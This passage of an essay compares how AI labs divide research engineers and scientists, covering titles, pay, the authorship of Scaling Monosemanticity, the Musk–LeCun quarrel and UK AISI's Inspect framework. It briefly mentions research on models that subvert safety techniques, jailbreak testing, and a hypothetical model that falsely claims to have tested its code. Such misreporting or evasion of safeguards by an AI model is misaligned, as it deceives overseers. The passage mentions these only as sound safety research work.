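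Shah's main reply was that a single role would produce a similar pattern "given the same people". He thought people with PhDs were usually better at leading research, so he would expect most leaders to have PhDs even if he assigned roles purely on merit. He attributed the difference mainly to scientists having more experience.

That may well be true, but the reply leaves out two effects of having separate titles. An able person without a PhD may expect to get the lesser job and go to a company with one title instead, so the staff wouldn't be the same. People also learn to lead research partly by doing it. If engineers get fewer chances to choose questions, they will develop research taste more slowly, and a few years later a manager who judges only on merit will still prefer the scientists.

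The company has since loosened its entry requirements, at least on some teams. In the February 2025 notice, Shah said that scientists didn't need a PhD if they could show comparable research skill. The Loss of Control advert doesn't require one. A talented engineer is therefore less likely to be shut out of the scientist job, though this is little evidence of who leads projects after joining.

In his notice, Shah also roughly compared DeepMind's safety output with Anthropic's. The two companies had published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety over 2023 and 2024, and he thought Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team, so DeepMind's seemed more productive per person. He called this "a very dumb baseline". Even if the numbers are right, the companies differ in much more than their job titles, and a count of papers leaves out the work that he later said his team most needed.

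People who change title would provide better evidence. If an engineer becomes a scientist and starts leading projects within a few months, the title probably mattered, since research ability doesn't usually improve that fast. If the engineer had already been leading projects for a year, the new title only recognised the work they were doing. A company could also take engineers and scientists who joined with similar experience and did equally well on the same research exercise, marked by people who didn't know their titles, and compare how many from each group were leading projects three years later.

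Project results could also help show whether the company sorts people fairly. If engineers have to be unusually good before they can lead, their projects should turn out better on average than those led by scientists, whereas fair sorting should produce little difference. Judges would need to assess the projects without knowing who had led them, perhaps by whether the methods ended up in Gemini. Neither Shah nor his critics gave such figures, and one safety team might need several years to collect enough of them because only a few people are likely to change title or lead their first project in any year.

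## Anthropic: one title for engineers and scientists

Anthropic merged the two jobs more fully than Google DeepMind did, at least formally. In July 2025 the company wrote on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that the boundary between engineering and research had "dissolved with the advent of large models". It gave everyone it hired for either kind of work the title "Member of Technical Staff".

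Anthropic still distinguished between engineers and scientists when hiring. Applicants tended to fall into separate groups by how much engineering and research they had done, so it designed its interviews around those groups. It advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they would do much better in the interviews, and promised them as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. As evidence, it noted that all its papers had engineers among their authors, often as first author.

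Anthropic has since rewritten the page. In the newer version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it repeats the claim about authors and says that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering", but it no longer mentions a single title. The omission may only be due to the page being shorter, and it doesn't show that the company has changed its titles. But Anthropic also dropped a similar sentence from its job adverts. In *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, which was online in April 2024, it said it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to contribute to both. Its later adverts keep the rest of that paragraph but not this sentence.

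### One advert for alignment work

Anthropic's alignment jobs come closest to the original policy. The *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job has one list of requirements and one salary range, $315,000 to $340,000 in San Francisco. The London version pays £250,000 to £270,000. Applicants need significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with safety research. Published papers are a plus, and so is experience with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Applicants don't need a degree if they have equivalent experience.

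The example projects cover most stages of an experiment. A new hire might train a language model to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and see how well it succeeds, or build tools to test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The same person might contribute ideas, figures and writing to a paper.

Anthropic doesn't specify how much of each kind of work a person does, or who chooses the research questions. In the hypothetical project on false claims about testing code, one hire could spend months on the training code while another designed the comparisons and read the model's answers, and both would fit the advert. Anthropic asks for people who "pick up slack, even if it goes outside your job description", which suggests that it expects staff to divide the work among themselves.

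By adding "Scientist" to the title, Anthropic seems to have opened an existing engineering job to scientists without writing a new one for them. The 2024 advert was for a research engineer and had the same requirements and the same six example projects as the joint advert. In the joint advert, Anthropic still describes the successful applicant as a research engineer.

### Why interpretability became an engineering problem

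As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list rarely stands for one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others.

To separate the concepts, Anthropic's interpretability team trains a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of "features" drawn from a large dictionary:

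x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between x̂ and the real activations x, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so only a few features account for any one token, and a person has a chance of working out what each one means.

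In October 2023 the team published a paper applying this method to a tiny one-layer model. Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some of the features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, to security holes in code and to descriptions of people lying. They warned that finding a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies.

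In *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), Anthropic wrote that its early interpretability papers needed relatively little engineering, but its larger experiments needed a great deal, for example to shuffle data.

The autoencoder learns from stored activations, which the team has to shuffle. Otherwise the autoencoder may learn patterns that come only from the order in which they were saved, for instance because neighbouring activations come from the same passage of text. At first all the data fitted on one GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models, and shuffling was trivial.

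When the data no longer fit in memory, the team chose a shuffling method it could write quickly. It divided the shuffled output into equal slices and gave each slice to a separate job. Each job read the entire dataset and saved the items that belonged in its slice. The shuffle took hours at first and later took days. By the time of the 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion data points of about 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

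The team then found a better method in a blog post and extended it to work in several passes. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, 1,000 jobs in the first pass each read a different 100 gigabytes, shuffle it and write it out as 100 files of 1 gigabyte. The first files from all the jobs contain the first hundredth of the final data, the second files the second hundredth, and so on. The first pass therefore replaces one shuffle of 100 terabytes with 100 shuffles of 1 terabyte. A second pass turns each of these into 100 shuffles of 10 gigabytes, which fit in memory, and a third pass finishes them.

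Each pass reads the data once, so the jobs read 300 terabytes in total. Under the old method, 1,000 jobs of the same size would each have read all 100 terabytes, for a total of 100,000 terabytes. The gap widens as the dataset grows. If the data doubles, the old method needs twice as many jobs and each reads twice as much, so the total quadruples. The new method needs one more pass only when the data grows a hundredfold.

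None of this is new computer science, as Anthropic acknowledged. A software engineer who knew nothing about language models could write the code, but might not know when it was worth writing. Suppose each quick shuffle takes two days and the better one takes two weeks to build. The better one makes up for its build time after seven shuffles, but only if the team is still using sparse autoencoders by then. Anthropic's team didn't know at the start whether the method would work, and it put off major infrastructure work until the results looked promising. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the team, its members thought it important for researchers to recognise which code they would soon throw away and which was worth optimising.

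Someone also has to decide how random the order needs to be. In the new method, each 1% of the output gets exactly the same amount of data from each job, which a perfectly random shuffle wouldn't guarantee. This difference is probably harmless for training an autoencoder, but only someone who knows what the shuffle is for can be sure.

Anthropic's other example was the pages that show what a feature responds to. For each of several million features, the team wanted the tokens that activated it most strongly and a random sample of others, from a dataset of 100 million tokens. It could find those in one pass through the data. But it also needed the activations of the surrounding tokens, which were scattered across the dataset and hard to read separately from the rest. So the team added a pass that sorted the activations into a separate file for each group of features. Without these pages, researchers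 would have found it much harder to learn that feature 31,164,353 responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic concluded from examples like these that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability, and ultimately in safety research. The post was a recruiting piece, written when the team had 18 members and wanted at least five more senior engineers. Its examples make a good case that the team needed people who could build such systems, but they are weaker evidence that engineering limited the field, because several of the problems Templeton and colleagues listed in their paper were scientific. They had no direct way to measure whether a set of features was good. They thought many features were spread over several layers, which their method couldn't handle properly. They also estimated that finding every feature in Sonnet with existing methods would take much more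 computing power than training Sonnet had, so the field needed more efficient algorithms.

Making the autoencoders larger had also begun to bring smaller gains. About 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many working ones. More infrastructure would let the team train an even bigger autoencoder, but the team would also need to work out why so many features died.

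Anthropic has since made the same claim more firmly. A version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability* that was on a job board in June 2026 said that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck". It added that the team's methods were now part of safety audits of Anthropic's most advanced models. These audits have deadlines, and a late result is less useful to an audit than to a paper, so reliable tools probably matter more than they did in 2024.

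### How the interpretability jobs separated

Anthropic's interpretability job adverts changed as the engineering work grew. In an older, April 2024 version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic asked engineers to develop methods for reverse-engineering models, design and run experiments, build infrastructure and communicate the results. It has since listed nearly the same duties for scientists in *Research Scientist, Interpretability*.

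In Anthropic's newer advert for engineers, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, engineers implement and analyse experiments, make research workflows run reliably at large scale, and build tools for their own team and others. One example project is a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations. Applicants should have at least five to ten years' experience building software, whereas scientists need a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability.

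The two jobs still overlap heavily. Anthropic tells applicants for the scientist job that "every team member writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results", and it offers $315,000 to $560,000 for either job. But only the scientist's duties now include developing new methods and communicating results publicly. Anthropic has also advertised a job on a new infrastructure project within the team, which aims to give every researcher secure and easy access to the company's models. That job is closer to ordinary software engineering, since the system's users are colleagues with their own experiments.

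Anthropic has a joint advert for engineers and scientists in alignment but separate ones in interpretability, probably because the work differs. Many of the alignment projects that Anthropic describes involve scripts, prompts and training runs that one person could manage, at least with good shared tools. Interpretability can require work such as a three-pass shuffle of 100 terabytes, which is more of a specialist's job.

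### Who did what on *Scaling Monosemanticity*

The paper by Templeton and colleagues describes in detail what each of its 26 authors did. The table below sorts those contributions by type of work. It counts people who assisted as well as those who led, and some of the classifications are judgement calls. The last row covers the figures and the published web page, not the prose.

| Type of work | Authors | Number |
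|---|---|---|
| Leading the project or guiding the research overall | Henighan, Olah | 2 |
| Proposing a method or designing an experiment | Ameisen, Batson, Bricken, Conerly, Cunningham, Lindsey, MacDiarmid, Pearce | 8 |
| Building infrastructure and tools | Ameisen, Bricken, Chen, Citro, Conerly, Cunningham, Henighan, Jones, Lindsey, Marcus, McDougall, Pearce, Rees, Templeton, Turner | 15 |
| Running experiments | Bricken, Chen, Conerly, Cunningham, Henighan, Lindsey, Marcus, Templeton | 8 |
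| Finding and analysing features | Ameisen, Batson, Bricken, Chen, Citro, Cunningham, Durmus, Freeman, Hume, Jermyn, Lindsey, MacDiarmid, McDougall, Mosconi, Olah, Pearce, Sumers, Tamkin, Templeton, Turner | 20 |
| Making the figures | Ameisen, Bricken, Carter, Chen, Citro, Cunningham, Jermyn, Lindsey, Marcus, Olah, Pearce, Turner | 12 |

The team had already asked in its previous paper whether a method that worked on a one-layer model would also work on a large one, so the table has no row for choosing the question. Tom Henighan led the project to answer it, and Chris Olah gave high-level guidance.

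There was a lot of overlap, but most people still specialised. Seventeen of the 26 authors appear in more than one row, and 13 in at least three. Ten people both built tools and analysed features, although two count as builders only because they helped clean up the code. Five built tools without analysing features, and ten did the reverse. The remaining author, Shan Carter, managed the whole interpretability team and helped with the figures. Only Trenton Bricken, Hoagy Cunningham and Jack Lindsey designed, built, ran and analysed something, which is roughly what Anthropic now says every member of the team does. That comparison is a little unfair, because someone might do all four over a year but not for one paper. Some authors probably also came from other teams, since the interpretability team had only 18 members.

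One change to the training formula shows why the overlap was useful. The sum that approximates the activations stays the same if fᵢ is halved and the length of dᵢ is doubled. If the penalty counted only fᵢ, training could reduce it by lengthening the directions, without using fewer features. Until then the team had prevented this by keeping every direction at length 1. Bricken proposed multiplying the penalty on each fᵢ by the length of dᵢ instead, so that lengthening a direction no longer reduced the penalty and the team could drop the restriction. He tried the idea on a related problem, and Tom Conerly and Adly Templeton then confirmed that it helped here too. Templeton and colleagues called it one of the bigger improvements. Bricken also worked on the team's job-scheduling software, and Conerly and Templeton had built much of the system on which they tested his idea.

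Conerly also persuaded the team to train a standard set of baseline autoencoders at regular intervals. The baselines served both as the kind of test engineers run to find out whether new code has broken something and as the control group scientists need for their experiments.

### Testing the claim about engineers as authors

Anthropic says that all its papers have engineers as authors and that engineers are often first author. *Scaling Monosemanticity* fits both claims. Its first two authors, Templeton and Conerly, are the only ones marked as core contributors, and most of their credits are for infrastructure and running experiments. Conerly has no credit for analysing features. In many research groups, someone with Conerly's credits would appear in the middle of the author list or only in the acknowledgements.

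But the paper doesn't show whether Templeton and Conerly were engineers in Anthropic's sense. It doesn't list job titles, which wouldn't have helped anyway because engineers and scientists share one. Anthropic might mean people who came through its engineering interviews, or people who do mostly engineering. If it means the latter, the first part of the claim is bound to hold for a paper like this one, because more than half of the authors built tools. The second part is much more informative, but one paper can't establish "often". This is also a favourable case, since Anthropic chose the project as its example of how much engineering interpretability needs. Its earlier papers on small models would be a harder test.

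The author list of a later paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives a little more evidence. The paper traced how another Claude model arrived at its answers, and 18 of its 27 authors had worked on *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Lindsey, the first author, had both built tools and run experiments in 2024. The seven core contributors included Emmanuel Ameisen, Brian Chen, Adam Pearce and Craig Citro, who had all built software for the 2024 paper and used it to study features. Conerly, Jonathan Marcus, Henighan and Andy Jones, who had built tools in 2024 without analysing features, were authors again but not core contributors.

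This might mean that engineers who also analyse results are more likely to get the leading places. It might equally mean that the 2025 paper was more about findings than infrastructure, so different people did most of the work. Templeton, who had helped with analysis in 2024, wasn't a core contributor either. Two papers from one team are too few to tell these explanations apart, and interpretability may not be typical of Anthropic's safety research.

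Engineers who worked further from the research weren't authors of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton and colleagues thanked the Systems team, which supported the computing cluster, and the teams that had trained Claude 3 Sonnet, but didn't name their members. Limiting authorship this way is reasonable, since otherwise much of the company would be an author of every paper, but it means that "engineers as authors" refers only to engineers inside the research project.

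### What one title can hide

The main objection to a single title is that it can hide from outsiders how people who share it differ in level, pay and influence.

In its 2024 alignment advert, Anthropic offered $280,000 to $600,000, so one successful applicant could earn more than twice as much as another. The company said pay would depend partly on a person's place on its "internal performance ladders", which took account of past experience, relevant education and interview performance. If education raises a person's level, people with PhDs may start higher than engineers with the same title.

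The newer interpretability adverts are more reassuring because Anthropic offers engineers and scientists the same pay range, whereas Google DeepMind's Safety Oversight team offers its scientists about 19% more than its engineers. However, Anthropic's range is wide enough to allow a gap at least that large. Both adverts would still be accurate if most of the scientists earned near $500,000 and most of the engineers near $350,000. There is no public evidence of such a gap, but Anthropic would have to publish its average pay for each group to rule it out.

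Even if Anthropic's employees share one formal title, its job adverts sometimes distinguish them by seniority as well as profession. For example, the advert *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* is for someone with at least eight years' experience to join a team trying to build an AI scientist. "Staff" is a common term for a senior engineer.

Influence is the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic promises engineers as much input as anyone else, but a large project still needs someone to decide what to do. *Research Manager, Interpretability* describes a manager who works with a research lead on the team's direction and turns research ideas into "tangible goals". The research lead doesn't manage people, so an engineer could in principle reach that position without becoming a manager, but the advert doesn't give the number who have. The top of the salary range for managers ($340,000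 to $425,000) is also well below the top of the range for engineers and scientists, which suggests that people don't have to become managers to be well paid.

A contribution statement is only partial evidence of influence. It can show that the team adopted Conerly's proposal for regular baselines, but not whether the team rejected other proposals from engineers or who decided how to divide the computing power. It also covers only projects that the company published.

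Piskala didn't address these problems. The paper treats Anthropic's careers page as evidence that the company's contributions come from both engineers and scientists, and credits the shared title with encouraging constant exchange between them. Yet Piskala accepts that scientists elsewhere may have higher rank or pay than engineers who do similar work. A company can give both groups the same title and still keep those differences in rank and pay.

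Shah argues that if DeepMind had a single role, much the same people would lead projects, and this argument also applies to Anthropic. Anthropic still gets two fairly distinct groups of applicants, so if Shah is right, the people who came through its research interviews should lead most of its projects. Anthropic could check this more easily than DeepMind could, because it knows which interviews each person took. Since everyone has the same title afterwards, the title couldn't explain a difference in who leads projects.

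Even if the two groups turned out quite different, one title could have advantages. One of Chip Huyen's interviewees turned down a job for a startup that would call them a scientist, and an applicant to Anthropic has no reason to do that for the title. An engineer who gradually takes on more of the research doesn't need to apply for a different job or wait for a committee to approve a new title. The disadvantage is mainly for people outside the company, including applicants, who have to rely on Anthropic's word that engineers have an equal say.

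## xAI, 2025: abolishing the title of researcher

OpenAI and Anthropic gave engineers and scientists one title without much public argument. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models, the argument took place in public in the summer of 2025. It wasn't about safety research, but it raised the question of whether to judge engineers and scientists by the same standard, which also matters to safety teams.

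### An advert and two replies

On 29 July 2025 Aditya Gupta, an xAI employee, posted on X that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to help scale up its reinforcement learning environments using feedback from users. Musk replied that the distinction between the two titles was "false nomenclature" and "a thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system", and that xAI was deleting it that day. "There are only engineers," he wrote, calling "researcher" a relic of academia. He claimed that SpaceX did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all the world's university labs combined, without using such a "pretentious, low-accountability term". According to NDTV, Gupta then posted a correction saying he was looking for "solid engineers".

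Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared Musk's post on LinkedIn and disagreed with it. He wrote that a company that doesn't distinguish research from engineering and evaluates researchers and engineers by the same criteria runs "the risk of killing breakthrough innovation". The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research* quotes more of his reply.

Musk and LeCun had already argued over what counts as research. In May 2024, LeCun told Musk that he didn't seem to understand how research works, and Musk asked what research LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun answered that he had published over 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk replied, "That's nothing," according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

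### Musk's case against the word

Musk's few sentences contain two separate complaints, one of which is about rank. If researchers and engineers at xAI do the same kind of work, separate titles can only put one group above the other. Chip Huyen gives this some support in *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, where she wrote that research scientists "should, first and foremost, be engineers" but often earn more.

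However, this is a better argument against unequal treatment than against the word "researcher", since people with the same title can still differ in pay and influence.

The other complaint is about accountability. Musk didn't explain it, but presumably he meant that an engineer's product either works or doesn't, while a researcher can always say that a failed project taught the team something. SpaceX supports his point well because everyone can see whether a rocket reaches orbit. Much of xAI's work is similar, since a training environment that doesn't improve the model is of little use.

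Safety research often lacks such a test. If a team looks for signs of deception in a model and finds none, the model may be honest or the team's method may be weak, and the team might not learn which for years. Calling its members engineers wouldn't make them more accountable. It would help more to have another group repeat the work, or to plant a deceptive habit in a copy of the model and see whether the method detects it.

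### LeCun's case for two standards

LeCun argued that research develops new scientific principles through long-term exploration, whereas engineering builds practical applications with short-term objectives. In a later post on X, he described the difference as one of method. He wrote that an engineer tries several solutions to a problem and stops when one is good enough, while a scientist asks new questions, compares various solutions, sometimes with old ones, and writes about the results, using methods sound enough to survive the scorn of other scientists.

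In the invented project on a model that falsely claims to have tested its code, someone working as an engineer, in LeCun's sense, would try different kinds of safety training until one brought the false claims close to zero. Someone working as a scientist would also compare that training with the other kinds and check whether it had removed the habit or only suppressed it. A company that has to release the model next week needs the engineer's answer, but it would be unwise to publish that answer as a finding about safety training.

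LeCun's conclusion also depends on people choosing projects by how their employer will judge the work. Suppose a three-year project produces nothing usable until the end, and managers review it every six months. If they have a 20% chance of cancelling it at each of the five reviews before the end, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving them all. A researcher who knows this has good reason to propose a shorter project, even if the long one would be worth more.

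His historical evidence is weaker. He cited the standalone labs at Bell, IBM and Xerox PARC, and said that breakthroughs require teams with "a long horizon and minimal constraints from product development and management". But these labs are famous because they succeeded, and a fair test would include protected labs that produced little. And the Transformer came from Google, where research was unusually close to products, although Google Brain had more freedom by then.

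Musk and LeCun were partly arguing about different things, since Musk was attacking the use of two titles and LeCun wanted research and engineering judged by separate standards. A company can give everyone one title and still judge a three-year study differently from a software release. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, two of LeCun's examples, used a shared title.

### Where "member of technical staff" came from

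Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, called its professional staff "members of technical staff" by the late 1920s. The title covered physicists, mathematicians and engineers, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, held it. In *なぜAI企業は社内で「ソフトウェアエンジニア」と呼ばなくなったのか*, a Japanese article on the title's return, 一色 (Isshiki) writes that it didn't put everyone on the same level, since by the 1960s it was the highest of four grades, with "technical aide" at the bottom.

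One Bell Labs technician received several patents for inventions he made while working on a telephone switching system, but he still wasn't a member of technical staff. The company paid for him to take a bachelor's degree at night, and as he neared graduation in 1967 he was aiming for the title and a master's degree, according to Millersville Archives' *Bell Telephone Laboratories and Further Education*. So Bell Labs did have tiers of the kind Musk objects to, but they separated professional staff, including both scientists and engineers, from the people who assisted them.

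The title "member of technical staff" reached OpenAI through Xerox PARC, the California lab that did much of the early work on personal computers. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote on X in February 2023 that he had thought hard about titles when starting the company and hadn't wanted to divide people into researchers and engineers. Alan Kay, a computer scientist formerly at PARC, told him that the lab used "member of technical staff", and Brockman liked it. This account fits *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI* (High, 2016), which reported that Brockman named Kay as an influence and hoped to create a comparable lab.

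Musk also co-founded OpenAI, and his objection to dividing staff resembles Brockman's. But "engineer" is a less neutral title than "member of technical staff" because it is the name of one of the two groups. A scientist who has to call herself an engineer may reasonably conclude that her employer values the engineering half of her work more than the research half. LeCun's worry about standards therefore applies more strongly to Musk's version than to Brockman's.

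Even at OpenAI, the shared title didn't remove the distinction from everyday language. When the company had 45 staff, it wrote in its *Team update* that it was looking for "researchers and engineers", the same phrase that Musk later objected to in Gupta's post. It still advertised for a "Research Scientist" in 2025, according to *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025). Isshiki also describes a note on OpenAI's job adverts, in which the company explains that researchers and engineers share an internal title and that it uses "Senior Staff" in adverts to indicate the experience and technical leadership a job requires.

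Older technology companies usually put rank in the title, as Oracle does with its principal members of technical staff. AI companies leave it out, according to Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an analyst at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, cited in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?* (Dunham, 2026). He found people moving into the job from both internships and director positions. From conversations with Anthropic staff, he understood that the company still had internal levels and pay bands. He also suggested that a vague title might make it harder for rival recruiters to see what a person does, an effect unrelated to equality between engineers and scientists.

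### What xAI's adverts said afterwards

xAI doesn't seem to have made "engineer" its universal title. In December 2025, five months after Musk's announcement, 26% of its staff on LinkedIn described themselves as members of technical staff, compared with 39% at Anthropic and 31% at OpenAI. Nick Bloom and Gideon Moore of Stanford University did the analysis, according to Sky News Arabia's *مسمى وظيفي "غامض" ينتشر في شركات الـ AI.. فماذا يعني؟*.

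xAI had probably been using the title before the quarrel. American employers have to declare a salary to the Department of Labor when they sponsor a foreign worker for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled staff. Ellis, a website that compiles these declarations, lists 25 filings by X.AI LLC from 2023 to 2025, 20 of them from before 2025, and "Member of Technical Staff" is the job title for 15 positions. So Musk's order may have changed how xAI described its jobs in recruitment posts more than what it formally called its staff.

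In June 2026 the company, by then calling itself SpaceXAI, advertised for another member of technical staff. The duties listed in xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) include "cutting-edge research" on neural networks as well as design and implementation. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and five years' experience in AI research or development, or a master's and three years. Huyen wrote that research scientist jobs typically require a PhD, first-author papers at leading conferences, or both, so xAI's formal requirements for a job that included research were lower. A later xAI advert for a job in model training didn't require modelling experience.

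This doesn't show that the title lowered the barrier, since Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team has dropped the PhD requirement while keeping separate titles. The June advert is written like those that American companies place when they sponsor a foreign employee for permanent residence, so it may describe one person's job. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) points out that a single listing might lead to ten hires or none.

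The June advert also suggests that xAI had not abolished rank. The company says it has a "flat organizational structure", but the new hire would work with its "Principal and Staff engineering community" and mentor senior technical leaders. Principal and Staff are usual grades at a software company.

xAI's record since then is poor evidence for either man's view. In June 2026 LeCun called the company "kind of a failure", but he said this was because its founding team had left or been fired. He also had a rival startup by then, as The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* notes.

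### Pay under one title

Visa filings are useful here because some companies add the actual job in brackets after the shared title. The 2025 OpenAI figures below are averages from *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a table of visa records, and the 2017 figure is from Ellis' *OPENAI, INC. H1B Salaries*. The xAI figures are medians from a list Ellis updated in August 2026.

| Company | Title in the filing | Positions | Base salary |
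|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | Member of Technical Staff | 10 | $120,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Member of Technical Staff (Software Engineer) | 32 | $271,563 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Member of Technical Staff (Data Science) | 9 | $313,333 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Member of Technical Staff (Research Engineer) | 10 | $324,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Member of Technical Staff (AI Systems Engineer) | 9 | $342,222 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Member of Technical Staff (Hardware Engineering) | 9 | $378,333 |
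| xAI | Member of Technical Staff | 542 | $275,000 |
| xAI | Engineer | 31 | $270,000 |

In 2017 OpenAI's ten positions all had the same title and salary, although they may all come from one form. By 2025 its research engineers earned about 19% more on average than its software engineers, and its hardware engineers earned 17% more than its research engineers. These gaps probably reflect what competitors would pay for each skill. They don't fit Musk's picture of a research tier above an engineering tier very well, since hardware engineers earned the most on average.

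Scientists can still earn the most, but the employer can matter as much as the job title. OpenAI's filings list base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists (Shibu, 2026, *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*), while Anthropic declared as much as $690,000 for research engineers in 2025 (Nguyen, 2025, *What top US tech firms pay their employees*).

At xAI the median salaries for the two titles are only $5,000 apart, but salaries for members of technical staff range from $150,000 to $500,000. The figures don't show which of these staff do research. The list of visa filings also includes some from 2016 and 2017, before xAI existed, so a few rows must belong to another company. Visa filings cover only sponsored foreign workers and leave out bonuses and shares, which may be a large part of what these companies pay.

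### What a title is worth to the person who has it

Titles also affect where people choose to work. Huyen's candidate who chose a startup for the scientist title presumably thought it would help him later. Huyen saw this as a recruiting method, since startups can be more generous with titles than big companies. A company that calls everyone an engineer, as Musk's rule requires, can't recruit this way. It has to attract scientists with money, computing power or interesting problems, and some who expect to return to a university may still refuse. Isshiki makes a similar point about "member of technical staff". A future employer learns very little from that title unless it comes with a name like OpenAI or Anthropic.

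Intel has since changed both a title and the standard for the people who hold it, which is closer to what LeCun feared. In September 2026 it told its "Fellows", the senior scientists and engineers who had held that academic-sounding title since 1980, that they would become "Distinguished Engineers" on the same pay. Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, said the company now wanted technical leaders who combined deep expertise with "measurable tactical progress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel scraps 44-year-old 'Fellow' title for top scientists*. If LeCun is right, Intel's senior staff should start fewer long projects over the next few years. That would be easier to check at Intel than at xAI, where Musk announced a change of title but didn't say how the company would judge people's work.

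## The UK AI Security Institute: engineers who build one tool for many teams

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has research engineers inside its research teams and a central group of software engineers who build tools for all of those teams. The group's best-known tool is Inspect, a free software framework for testing language models.

### What Inspect does

Much of the code in a test of a language model has little to do with the question the test is meant to answer. The program has to send prompts to the model, try again when the connection fails, run many prompts at once without exceeding the developer's limits, and save the answers. If the model can write and run code, the program also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where that code can't do any damage. Inspect comes with all of this, so researchers only need to write the parts specific to their test.

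UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, describes three such parts. The dataset is a table of prompts, each with the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the series of steps that leads to the model's answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt and collects the reply, while others ask the model to criticise its own draft or let it work as an agent. The scorer marks the answer by comparing text or asking a model to grade it.

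The documentation's example uses the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can tell when someone else holds a false belief. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then review its answer, and the scorer uses a model to grade the result. This takes fewer than 20 lines of code. A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting.

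In the invented project on false claims about testing code, the dataset would be the coding requests, with and without deadlines. The solver would let the model work in a sandbox, and the scorer would compare the model's answers with a log of the programs it had run. Inspect would supply the sandbox and the log, but someone would still have to decide whether "this passes the tests" counts as a claim to have run them.

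### Who built it and who uses it

JJ Allaire, founder of the data science software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the Institute, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). The Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released it on 10 May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. It was the first AI safety testing platform led by a state-backed body to go on general release, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). IT Brief New Zealand reported that Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now hosts Inspect.

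The developers released 93 versions of Inspect between the start of 2026 and 26 September, about one every three days, according to the release history in UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). More than 240 people had contributed code by the summer, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. In June 2026 the code repository had 2,170 stars (a kind of bookmark) and 550 forks (copies people make to change the code), according to Good First Issue.

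Organisations that gave up their own tools for Inspect are better evidence of its usefulness than repository stars, which take almost no effort to give. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, had built a framework for its own needs and run tens of thousands of samples with it. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it explained why it switched after a three-month trial. It expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and spend perhaps weeks moving its old tests across. But it also expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents, and it had found converting its tests painful whenever it worked with a partner who used different software.

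METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, built a tool called Vivaria in 2023. It now recommends Inspect for new projects (*Vivaria*). METR still does a lot of its own engineering, including building a platform for running Inspect tests on rented computers.

Both organisations already had a working tool and took on the work of replacing it, though neither had to pay for Inspect's development. The Institute's director, Beaumont (2025), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics also use Inspect, but he doesn't name the companies.

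### Who owns which part

The Institute's Core Technology team works on Inspect, systems for running tests at scale and hosting for models whose weights are public. According to UK AISI's *Software Engineer*, a job advert for the team, a new hire might add a feature to a sandbox, work with outside developers or design infrastructure for a research project. They might also have to fix Inspect during a testing exercise because an AI company has changed its software. The Institute selects applicants on their code, communication, teamwork and ability to tackle hard problems, and doesn't ask them to design experiments.

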